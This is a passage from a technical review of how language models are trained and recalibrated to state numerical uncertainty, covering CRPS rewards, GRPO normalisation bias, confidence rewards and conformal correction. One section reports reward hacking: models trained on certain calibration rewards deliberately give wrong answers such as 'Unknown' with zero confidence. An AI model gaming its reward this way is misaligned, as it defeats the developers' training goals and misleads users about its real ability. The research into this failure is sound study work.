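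On the other four datasets, DAR had the best CRPS and the best weighted interval score, which averages interval scores over several levels. DAR's distributions are therefore usually the best by proper scoring rules, but at least part of the advantage comes from more accurate centres. On Lipophilicity, for instance, DAR's CRPS was slightly better than SFT's (0.498 against 0.505), although its spread was smaller relative to its error than SFT's was.

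Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of DAR's predicted SD and its error, pooled over the five datasets. This is surprisingly high, because even a perfect forecast has some tiny errors by luck. If errors were normal and the predicted SDs were perfect, a correlation of 0.91 across individual cases would require the SDs to vary so much that a typical one differed from the middle of the range by a factor of 11. Grouping similar cases before computing the correlation would raise it, as would pooling datasets with very different error sizes. The correlation is good evidence that DAR's spread is informative, but it probably isn't good evidence that the spread separates easy inputs from hard ones this well within a dataset.

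Written reasoning did not improve DAR in a separate comparison on ESOL. A version that reasoned before answering used 2,584 tokens per answer instead of 7, and its RMSE was 1.01 instead of 0.73. Its predictions also varied less. Park and colleagues caution that they tested only one small model on one task.

### The bias from a small set of rollouts

Some of the narrowness comes from the usual CRPS estimator, which gives too little credit for spread because it also compares each rollout with itself. Let G(x) be the probability that the true value is at most x, and F(x) the model's probability of the same thing. If X and X′ are independent rollouts and Y is the outcome, the expected CRPS of K rollouts is

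E|X − Y| − c · ½E|X − X′|, where c = (K − 1)/K.

To find the distribution that minimises this score, write each distance as a sum over thresholds. Two numbers lie on opposite sides of a threshold x for a total length equal to the distance between them. The first average is therefore the integral of F(1 − G) + G(1 − F) over all x, and ½E|X − X′| is the integral of F(1 − F). The expected score becomes

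∫ [F + G − 2FG − cF(1 − F)] dx.

The best F(x) can be found separately at each threshold. Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives

F = ½ + (G − ½)/c,

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. F reaches 0 where G = (1 − c)/2, and it reaches 1 where G = (1 + c)/2. The optimal model thus cuts equal tails from the true distribution, keeps the central share c, and scales it up so that the probabilities add up to 1.

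A 90% interval from the optimal model contains 90% of that central share, so it contains the true value with probability 0.9c. For K = 12, the model leaves out the lowest 4.2% and the highest 4.2% of the true distribution, and coverage is 82.5%. For K = 4, coverage is 67.5%. With one rollout, c is zero. The score is then just the absolute error, as *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, also notes, so the optimal model puts all its probability on the median.

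Leave-one-out credit alone does not change this optimum. S₋ₖ does not depend on rollout k, so subtracting it reduces the noise in the training signal without changing its average direction. But GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the full set's score S because S is the same for every rollout. Only the scores of the smaller sets remain, so the bias becomes that of a set with K − 1 rollouts.

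| Rollouts (K) | Coverage of a 90% interval, leave-one-out credit alone | Coverage after subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0% (collapse to the median) |
| 4 | 67.5% | 60% |
| 8 | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| 12 | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| 24 | 86.3% | 86.1% |

GRPO also divides the credits by their standard deviation. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits this step because it makes the strength of the signal depend on the particular rollouts in the group.

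Weather forecasters ran into the same bias earlier, because weather models take a lot of computing to run and a forecast is often a handful of runs, called an ensemble. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value, over random draws of both the ensemble and the outcome, is best when the two come from the same distribution. For normal distributions with the right mean, Ferro found that the usual CRPS was lowest when the forecast's SD was 0.38 of the true one with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.85 for 12 members. The values for two, four and eight members are close to the truncation result, in which a normal distribution cut to its central share has 0.38, 0.61 and 0.75 of the true SD.

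Ferro also proves that no useful fair score exists for an ensemble with one member. For any such score, a forecaster can work out which values have the best expected score and always report one of them. A score avoids rewarding this only if every value the forecaster might report has the same expected score. This is the general reason pointwise rewards fail, since a pointwise reward scores a one-member ensemble, and it is why the score has to compare at least two samples.

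The fair CRPS estimator removes the bias for two or more samples. It goes back to Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), who studied how ensemble size affects the expected score. With this estimator, c becomes 1 and the optimum is F = G, the true distribution. Roberts notes that this makes it attractive as a training loss when large ensembles would take too much compute, as is also the case in reinforcement learning.

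Using the fair estimator in DAR would be a small change. In the credit formula, it multiplies the average distance to the other rollouts by (K − 1)/(K − 2), or 1.1 for K = 12. It needs at least three rollouts, so that two remain when one is removed. The fair credits average exactly zero within each group, so subtracting the group mean no longer changes them and cannot bring the bias back.

Fair credits give a noisier signal when K is small. For the samples 3, 4 and 8, they are −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. The 8 now gets the most credit even though it is furthest from the target, and the 4 gets no more than the 3. This noise averages out over many inputs.

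Park and colleagues varied K from 4 to 24. On KBSS, the rank correlation was 0.59 with 4 rollouts, 0.65 with 8, and 0.66 with 12 or 24. On the synthetic task, RMSE was 1.78 with 4 rollouts and between 1.40 and 1.49 with more. Varying the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 also had modest effects. These tests measured accuracy, so they do not show whether coverage rises with K as the theory predicts.

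The fair estimator would remove this bias, but most of the shortfall in the raw SDs must have another cause. At K = 12, cutting the tails from a normal distribution reduces its SD by 19%, whereas DAR's SDs on the molecule datasets were three to eight times too small.

### One label per input

A more serious problem, which DAR shares with SFT, is that each training input has only one label. The argument that CRPS has its optimum at the true distribution depends on having many outcomes for the same input. If a program's measured memory use is always 10,000 bytes in the training data, the best set of rollouts for that program is twelve copies of 10,000, with a CRPS of zero. A model that could memorise every training label would therefore lose all its spread under DAR, as it would under a squared-error reward, although it would collapse to the labels rather than to the means.

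Park and colleagues acknowledge that CRPS recovers the true distribution when training uses repeated samples from it, but that DAR, which uses one target per input, does not guarantee this.

As with SFT, the model can learn a useful spread only by treating similar inputs alike. The table gives the average CRPS in bytes for the three earlier programs, which use 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 bytes, and for new programs of the same kind, whose memory use is equally likely to be any of those three values.

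| Model | Training programs | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises each label, and gives one of the three values with certainty for a new program | 0 | 889 |
| Gives each value a probability of one third | 444 | 444 |
| Always gives 10,000 | 667 | 667 |

CRPS has the advantage over squared error that a model does best by spreading its probability when it cannot distinguish the programs. If it can distinguish them, it does best on the training data by memorising, but is then the worst of the three on new programs. Its expected CRPS there is exactly twice the best achievable for any distribution, because a single random guess from the true distribution has an expected CRPS of E|X − X′|, and predicting the distribution itself halves this.

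The spread that DAR teaches thus depends on what the model fails to learn about the training inputs. That spread will be right for new inputs only if the model is as uncertain about the training inputs as it should be about new ones. Training runs for 300 steps of 256 inputs, which is about 13 passes through a code dataset of 6,000 examples and 64 passes through the 1,200 synthetic examples. A four-billion-parameter model could memorise many labels in that many passes, although a low learning rate limits how much its weights change.

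Memorisation may explain DAR's narrow raw distributions, but the experiments do not test for it. One test would be to compare the model's SDs and errors on training inputs with those on test inputs. If the errors were much smaller on the training inputs, the model would have learned its spread from cases that were too easy for it.

CRPS also gives only a weak incentive to correct a spread that is too narrow. For normal distributions with the right mean, an SD that is 3.4 times too small, as on ESOL, raises the expected CRPS by 18%, and collapsing to a single value raises it by only 41%. Moving the centre closer to the target can easily improve the score more than widening the spread, especially early in training.

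Early stopping can help if the developer chooses the checkpoint by a measure that gets worse when the model becomes certain of wrong values. Average CRPS on held-out inputs is such a measure, so DAR, unlike squared-error training, can use its own reward to choose the checkpoint.

Another possible remedy is to split the training data. A model could learn the centres of its distributions from one half and the spread from the other half, whose labels it did not see when learning the centres. The errors used to teach the spread would then be more like those on new inputs, but there would be fewer examples for each purpose.

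### Rewards based on many outcomes

Some tasks provide a whole distribution as the target, which removes the problem of having a single label. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) trains a model to answer survey questions as members of different demographic groups would. The target for each question and group is a histogram of real respondents' answers.

The reward for each sampled answer is the share of people who gave that answer minus its share of the model's samples. Suppose 30% of a group answered yes and 70% no, but only 10% of the model's samples are yes. Each sampled yes then gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and each no gets 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Training makes yes more likely until the shares match and both rewards are zero. A model that always gave the same answer could not match these shares.

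For ordered answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the reward uses cumulative differences instead, so it accounts for how far apart the answers are. This makes it similar to CRPS, which is also based on squared differences between cumulative distributions. The method still includes a separate pointwise reward for exactly matching an individual respondent's answer, which on its own would push the model towards the most common answer.

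Real histograms also require choosing which people to group together. Pooling all respondents would hide differences between groups, while grouping them by every demographic attribute at once would leave too few people in each group to estimate the shares. The researchers therefore use overlapping groups, each defined by a single attribute. In a dataset with one label per program, the model has to choose implicitly which programs to treat as alike.

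*MaD-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to a distribution that the developer specifies. The rewards depend on how often each category appears among the rollouts, and a synthetic choice task used 32 rollouts per prompt. Another experiment trained a model to match a target mix of natural or programming languages. When the prompt didn't specify a language, the base model wrote almost all its mathematics solutions in English and almost all its programs in Python. One version of the method, based on a KL divergence, needed a smoothed target because the original target gave some categories a probability of zero.

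*Sample What You Say* takes its targets from the distributions that a model states, and it includes proofs about the bias of a reward computed from a whole group of rollouts. Small groups are therefore also a concern when the target is a full distribution.

Rewards that count categories would work badly for most numerical predictions. A memory prediction can take thousands of values, so 12 or 32 rollouts will rarely repeat one, and we can learn almost nothing from their frequencies about whether the model predicts 5,460 bytes too often. Dividing the values into a few ranges would solve this but lose precision within each range. CRPS works without ranges because it uses the distances between the rollouts.

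CRPS could also use repeated measurements of the same quantity where they exist. Akhauri and colleagues timed each GPU kernel five times, so a reward could average the CRPS over the five timings instead of using only their median as the target. A model that memorised the training kernels would then still have to reproduce the variation between timings. But it would learn only how noisy the measurements are. For a new kernel, it would also be uncertain about the typical latency, and the repeated timings of other kernels contain no direct information about how large that uncertainty should be.

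The survey method has the same limitation. Each question has only one histogram per group, and a model can memorise it. The model may then reproduce human disagreement accurately on the training questions but still be far too certain about the share of people who choose each answer to a new question.

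## Training a model to state its own uncertainty

A model can also express its uncertainty within a single rollout by stating a distribution instead of one number. For example, it might give a 5th percentile of 8,000 bytes, a median of 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 13,000. A proper scoring rule then scores the distribution against the measured value. As with a pointwise reward, each rollout's reward doesn't depend on the other rollouts. Ferro's proof that no useful fair score exists for a single number doesn't apply here, because the reward scores a whole distribution.

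### Why the rollouts can agree

Take a model that states only the 90th percentile, q, and receives the negative pinball loss as its reward. Raising q by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 if the outcome is above q and adds 0.1 if it is below. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at most q, the expected change in the loss is

0.1 F(q) − 0.9 (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − 0.9.

This is negative until F(q) reaches 0.9, so the best q is the true 90th percentile. If, given what the model can infer from the code, a program's memory use is normally distributed with a mean of 10,000 bytes and an SD of 1,000, every rollout should state 11,282. The rollouts then have no spread, but the stated value still allows for an outcome well above the mean.

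The same holds for a stated probability. If an event has probability p and the rollouts state various values of q, the average Brier penalty is

(E q − p)² + Var(q) + p(1 − p).

The squared-error identity applies here too, and training still pushes the variance towards zero. But Var(q) now measures only disagreement between reports, so nothing is lost when it disappears. *ConfTuner* (2025), which fine-tunes models on a Brier loss over confidence tokens, proves that the optimal model puts all its probability on the token closest to the true chance of being right. The spread of repeated samples from such a model therefore does not indicate how uncertain the outcome is, and users have to read the stated probability.

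### Confidence in a single answer

Most experiments with this approach concern yes-or-no events, often whether the model's own answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

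For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Without the correctness term, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table shows the expected reward under three schemes when the model states its confidence honestly.

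| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the reward is correctness plus the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models exploit this. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. When the reward was a Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell below 0.1%. With correctness plus the log score, accuracy was 20% on easy questions and 2% on hard ones,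 compared with 63% and 21% for correctness alone. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. RLCR's reward kept accuracy at 63% and 20%.

This problem arises because a model can deliberately give a wrong answer. When the model instead states a distribution for a quantity it cannot affect, such as how much memory a program uses, a proper score for the distribution is enough. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a similar approach for questions, training only the confidence that the model states in an answer it has already given.

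The main RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On multi-paragraph questions, training on correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

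The RLCR reward improved calibration much more than the prompt to analyse uncertainty did. The model trained on correctness alone had never practised stating a confidence, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first, as RLCR models do, only lowered its ECE to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets unlike the training questions, the average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.46 for training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. A separate classifier that estimated whether each answer was correct did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on the others, but it required a second large model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparisons of this kind with matched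 data, models and computation.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same Brier-based reward by considering users who accept an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold, then averaging over thresholds. Other proper scores can also work as rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared several for predicting events, and all of them improved on the original model's Brier score and ECE. Training on the log score gave the lowest ECE, and training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score.

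### Several weighted answers

A single confidence score does not describe the alternatives to the model's answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to list three different answers in one rollout, each with its own confidence score. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the mean squared error of the three scores.

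On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be plausible, the ECE of the first diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.16 when the reward counted only correct answers. Listing three diagnoses took 510 tokens on average, while sampling a single-answer RLCR model three times took 1,378. The lists also contained more correct diagnoses (0.77 on average, against 0.65), but the first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

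The method worked less well on questions with one correct answer and missing information. ECE for the first answer was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. This tendency persisted after training, even though the reward penalised it.

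Percentiles suit most numerical predictions better than a list of exact values, since three exact guesses at a program's memory use would almost always miss. Percentiles also leave some probability for outcomes above the highest stated value or below the lowest.

### Stated distributions for continuous quantities

There appears to be little published work on training language models to state percentiles or intervals. In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko wrote that prediction intervals were unexplored even as a format for evaluating language-model forecasts.

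*GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to predict how much a rewritten GPU kernel will speed up a computation. The model reasons about the code and gives probabilities for eight ordered ranges of speedup. One version of the reward adds 1 for choosing the correct range and subtracts a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) computed over the ranges. If the true speedup is in the fifth range, a forecast split evenly between the fourth and fifth has a CRPS of 0.04, while one split evenly between the first and fifth has a CRPS of 0.14. The two parts of the reward do not conflict, because choosing the most likely range maximizes the first part on average and reporting the true distribution minimizes the average CRPS.

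Other methods use proper scoring rules for numerical predictions but do not train the model to state its uncertainty in writing. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies pinball loss to an output head that predicts a robot's movements. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) computes CRPS from the probabilities of the number tokens, so it does not need sampled rollouts. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) takes its uncertainty estimate from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. Because the reward depends on the prediction error, the critic's output indicates how large the error is likely to be.

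Stated percentiles have a practical advantage over these methods when the model reasons before answering, because the model can adjust them for what it found out and what it couldn't, and any user can read them. As with SFT and DAR, however, the model may memorise the single label for each training input and become too certain.

### How GRPO's normalisation breaks a proper score

Training with a proper scoring rule can still produce overconfident reports if the training algorithm changes the score. In GRPO, although subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cause overconfidence because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

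For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the model predicts 0.6 in one rollout and 0.8 in another. Both predictions are off by 0.1, so they should get the same average reward.

| Outcome | Probability | Brier reward for 0.6 | Brier reward for 0.8 | Normalised reward for 0.6 | Normalised reward for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −1 | +1 |
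| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −0.36 | −0.64 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The two rewards differ by 0.12 when the event happens and by 0.28 when it doesn't. The larger difference makes up for the lower frequency. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences equal to 2, so the more common outcome has more influence and the optimiser favours 0.8.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived a general formula for this bias. Let r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) be the rewards for stating q when the event does and does not happen, with group means μ₁ and μ₀ and SDs σ₁ and σ₀. For large groups, the expected normalised reward is approximately

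p (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

(GRPO also adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid division by zero.) Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected value is the correct one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts. This factor is the same for every report, so it does not change which report is best.

The bias is small when the rollouts state widely different probabilities and grows as they converge, because the reward is then nearly linear in q. After normalisation, a report's reward is its distance above the group's average report, in SDs, if the event happens, and minus that distance if it does not. The average reward is therefore 2p − 1 times the distance. Higher reports get a higher average reward whenever p is above one half, however high the group already is, and lower reports do whenever p is below one half. This holds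 for any smooth proper score, including the Brier and log scores.

Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to state probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 under a log-score reward. After training with GRPO, the model stated 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it.

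They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. They tested GRPO with and without dividing by the SD, along with two algorithms that never divide by it. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others, and PPO compares it with a critic's estimate.

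| Algorithm | Simulated data, ECE | Simulated data, accuracy | Gene data, ECE | Gene data, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below one half, so it could not reveal the overconfidence. The validation reward began to fall early in GRPO's run on the gene data, which could have revealed it. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other algorithms, to see where it converged. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation reward would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

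The well-calibrated models in the gene study had made 15 passes through the training data, and their probabilities were still accurate for genes that were not in it. At least for this yes-or-no task, repeated training on the same labels, which risks memorisation, did not make the models overconfident.

### A replication with forecasting agents

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the division in a more realistic setting. Its system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and state probabilities for an event's possible outcomes. The training questions came from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket, and many had more than two possible outcomes.

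They extended the formula to any number of outcomes. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the SD of the rewards when k occurs, normalised training steers the reported probabilities towards values proportional to q(k)/σₖ. The result is overconfident if likelier outcomes have smaller SDs. In other cases, dividing by σₖ can flatten the distribution or shift probability between outcomes. The formula assumes that all rollouts in a group have the same evidence, which is not quite true of agents that run their own searches.

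Ye and colleagues trained two pairs of models, one pair with a Brier reward and the other with a log-score reward. The models in each pair differed only in the division. The table gives results for 3,188 forecasts per model. A lower Brier score is better, and an invalid forecast counts as 2, the worst possible score.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Invalid forecasts with division | Invalid forecasts without division |
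|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. About half of the difference in the first pair comes from invalid forecasts, and without them the scores are roughly 0.714 and 0.672. In the second pair, invalid forecasts were rare in both models and explain none of the difference. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid for both models in a pair, the models trained without the division still scored significantly better. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the models trained with the division were too confident.

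AlphaBet's main version omits the division and trains on several dates for each event. It reached a Brier score of 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Most of the measured gain came from making better forecasts with the same evidence rather than from finding better articles. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving fixed sets of articles to different models. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's. Switching from the original model's articles to the trained model's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

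### What the division would do to stated intervals

These experiments all concern yes-or-no events or a list of possible outcomes. Conclusions about real-valued targets are inferences from the formula, not experimental results.

Suppose that rollouts state 90% intervals with the correct centre and slightly different widths, and that the reward is the negative interval score. If the outcome falls inside the intervals, an extra unit of width lowers the reward by 1. If it falls outside, the extra unit raises the reward by 9, because it moves the nearer end half a unit closer to the outcome, which reduces the penalty by 10. These effects balance when the intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Dividing the rewards by their SD across the rollouts makes the two effects equal in size, so they balance only when the intervals contain the outcome half the time.

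More generally, surprising outcomes produce larger differences in reward, and the division reduces their influence. If the rollouts instead state the SD of a normal distribution, the effect is in the same direction but weaker. A wider distribution then gets the better reward only if the outcome is more than one stated SD from the mean under the log score, or more than 0.83 stated SDs under CRPS. The stated SD settles where half of outcomes fall beyond this threshold, as the table shows for normally distributed outcomes.

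| What each rollout states | Reward | Stated width relative to the correct width | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% interval | Interval score | 0.41 | 50% |
| A normal distribution | Log score | 0.67 | 73% |
| A normal distribution | CRPS | 0.81 | 82% |

A single stated percentile would do even worse. Outcomes above and below it would shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the model's "90th percentile" would drift to the median.

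These figures apply to rollouts whose reports are similar and differ only in width. The figures will change if the reports also differ in centre, though surprising outcomes should still have too little influence. This bias should be weaker early in training, when the reports vary widely.

Park and colleagues train DAR with the same normalisation. It may contribute to DAR's narrow distributions, but nobody appears to have isolated its effect there. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* compares GRPO with ReMax, which omits the division, but mainly on accuracy.

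Removing the division is easy, and Tan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and RLCR's developers all did so. With numerical targets, however, the division also stops a few enormous programs from dominating the training. A developer can keep this benefit by dividing by something that does not depend on the outcome, such as the SD of all the training targets, or by scoring logarithms when every value is positive. Dividing all the rewards for an input by a constant fixed in advance changes how much that input counts but does not change the best report for it.

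## Correcting the uncertainty after training

If a model's intervals are too narrow, a developer can widen them without retraining the model. Recalibration methods compare the model's predictions with the true values in a set of held-out cases, estimate how wrong the uncertainty is, and correct new predictions accordingly. The model must not have trained on these cases, because its errors are usually smaller on training cases than on new ones. The developer needs another set of cases to test the correction, since it tends to look good on the cases used to fit it.

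### One factor for every prediction

Temperature scaling adjusts the spread by applying a temperature, T, to the probabilities of the possible values. For a normal distribution, this multiplies the SD by √T, so doubling the spread takes a temperature of 4. The developer chooses the T with the best score on the held-out cases. If token probabilities are available, software can try many temperatures without calling the model again. It can also apply the temperature to complete numbers, which avoids the uneven effects of applying it digit by digit.

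Without token probabilities, the developer has to draw new samples at every temperature. Epstein and colleagues describe such a search but did not run it because of the cost. Trying seven temperatures on 500 questions, with 100 samples per question at each temperature, would take 350,000 samples.

A simpler method multiplies every predicted SD by the same factor, s, and leaves the point estimates unchanged. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, choose the factor that gives the best log score on held-out cases. For normal distributions, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, give the solution as a formula:

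s = √(average of (y − μ)²/σ²),

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and SD for each case. If errors are typically three times the predicted SD, s is about 3.

This method needs few held-out cases because it estimates only one number. Laves and colleagues compared it with a small neural network that learned a more flexible correction, and the network tended to overfit the held-out images. But the formula is sensitive to extreme errors. If 99 errors are one predicted SD and one is 100 predicted SDs, s is about 10 instead of 1. A single wrong exponent token could therefore make every interval about ten times too wide.

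### Relabelling the percentiles

Quantile recalibration can also correct the shape of the distributions. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) start from the PIT values of the held-out cases. A case's PIT value is the predicted probability of a value at or below the true one. They compute the share of PIT values at or below each level p, then fit an increasing curve through these shares. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the predicted 95th percentile, the method relabels that prediction as the 80th percentile.

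The procedure lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight datasets tested, and the error of Bayesian linear regression on six. It needs enough held-out cases to estimate a whole curve.

Recalibration also needs a forecast that extends far enough into the tails. If a normal forecast has the correct mean but half the true SD, the true 95th percentile is at the forecast's 99.95th percentile, which 64 samples can't locate. If more than 5% of the true values lie above all of the model's samples, assigning new percentiles to the samples can't produce a correct 95th percentile.

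Levi and colleagues object that the method can make uninformative forecasts look perfectly calibrated. In their example, outcomes come from a standard normal distribution, and each forecast is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero. The forecasts' widths are random and unrelated to the outcomes, yet the PIT histogram is exactly flat, because the ratio of two independent normal variables has a Cauchy distribution. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) proposes a recalibrator that takes features of each forecast as input, so it can correct wide and narrow forecasts differently, though it has more to learn from the held-out cases.

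### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction guarantees a minimum average coverage without assuming that errors are normal or that the model is any good. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the approach in the early 2000s. Starting from the model's interval [L, U] for each held-out case, the developer computes a score:

score = max(L − y, y − U).

Each held-out case gets a score equal to the distance by which its interval misses the true value y, and the score is negative if y lies inside the interval. With n held-out cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

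Suppose there are 19 held-out programs and the target coverage is 90%. The correction is then the 18th smallest score, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. Eleven of the model's intervals contain the true memory use, and the other eight miss by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 15 kilobytes. The 18th smallest score is 7, so a new interval of 40 to 52 kilobytes becomes 33 to 59. The correction would be the same if the largest miss were 15,000 kilobytes.

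This works because the new program's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking if the program is of the same kind as the 19 held-out ones. Its score therefore has at least an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest held-out score. If the 18th score had been negative, the same rule would have narrowed the intervals.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out cases as well as over new predictions. With 19 held-out cases, the coverage of a particular correction has an SD of 6.5 percentage points and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 500 cases, the SD is 1.3 points. A 95% target needs at least 19 cases and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide interval is guaranteed to reach the target.

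### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues tested conformal correction on FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad competitions. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten, in this case 13, for 10¹³. Epstein's team used 500 questions to fit the corrections and 500 to test them.

The three commercial models were small and inexpensive, and are now well out of date. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. The third was a 2025 Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in its text and Grok 4 Fast in its results table.

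On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage hardly changed when the prompt asked for a different confidence level. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Target level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities | Interval score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
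| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

For the token-probability method, the model answered with a single whole number, and software collected the most likely values until their total probability reached the target. At the 90% level, this raised coverage but worsened the interval score because the intervals became much wider. The interface returned only the 20 most likely first tokens, which may be one reason coverage did not rise above 90%.

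Conformal correction brought coverage close to the target for all three models and improved every interval score. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 54%, and the average across the three models fell by 59%.

The improvement is largest at 99% because, at that level, the interval score adds 200 points for each order of magnitude by which an interval misses. If GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals were a few orders of magnitude wide, a score of 238 means that the misses averaged about three orders of magnitude. With 500 held-out questions, the correction is the fifth-largest miss, which could be huge because some answers in the dataset may be as extreme as 10¹⁰⁰. The corrected intervals have the right coverage but could be dozens of orders of magnitude wide, and the paper does not report their widths.

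### The truncated-distribution hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident because they use only part of the reasonable distribution implied by the information available to them. Under this hypothesis, called the perception tunnel, a model bases each response on a random slice containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. Its 90% interval is then the middle 90% of the slice, which contains 0.9β of the full distribution.

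With β = 0.65, the hypothesis predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels in the table. Measured coverage for GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals was 63%, 59% and 64%. This is a fairly good match, but coverage would also be nearly constant if the model gave the same intervals regardless of the requested confidence level.

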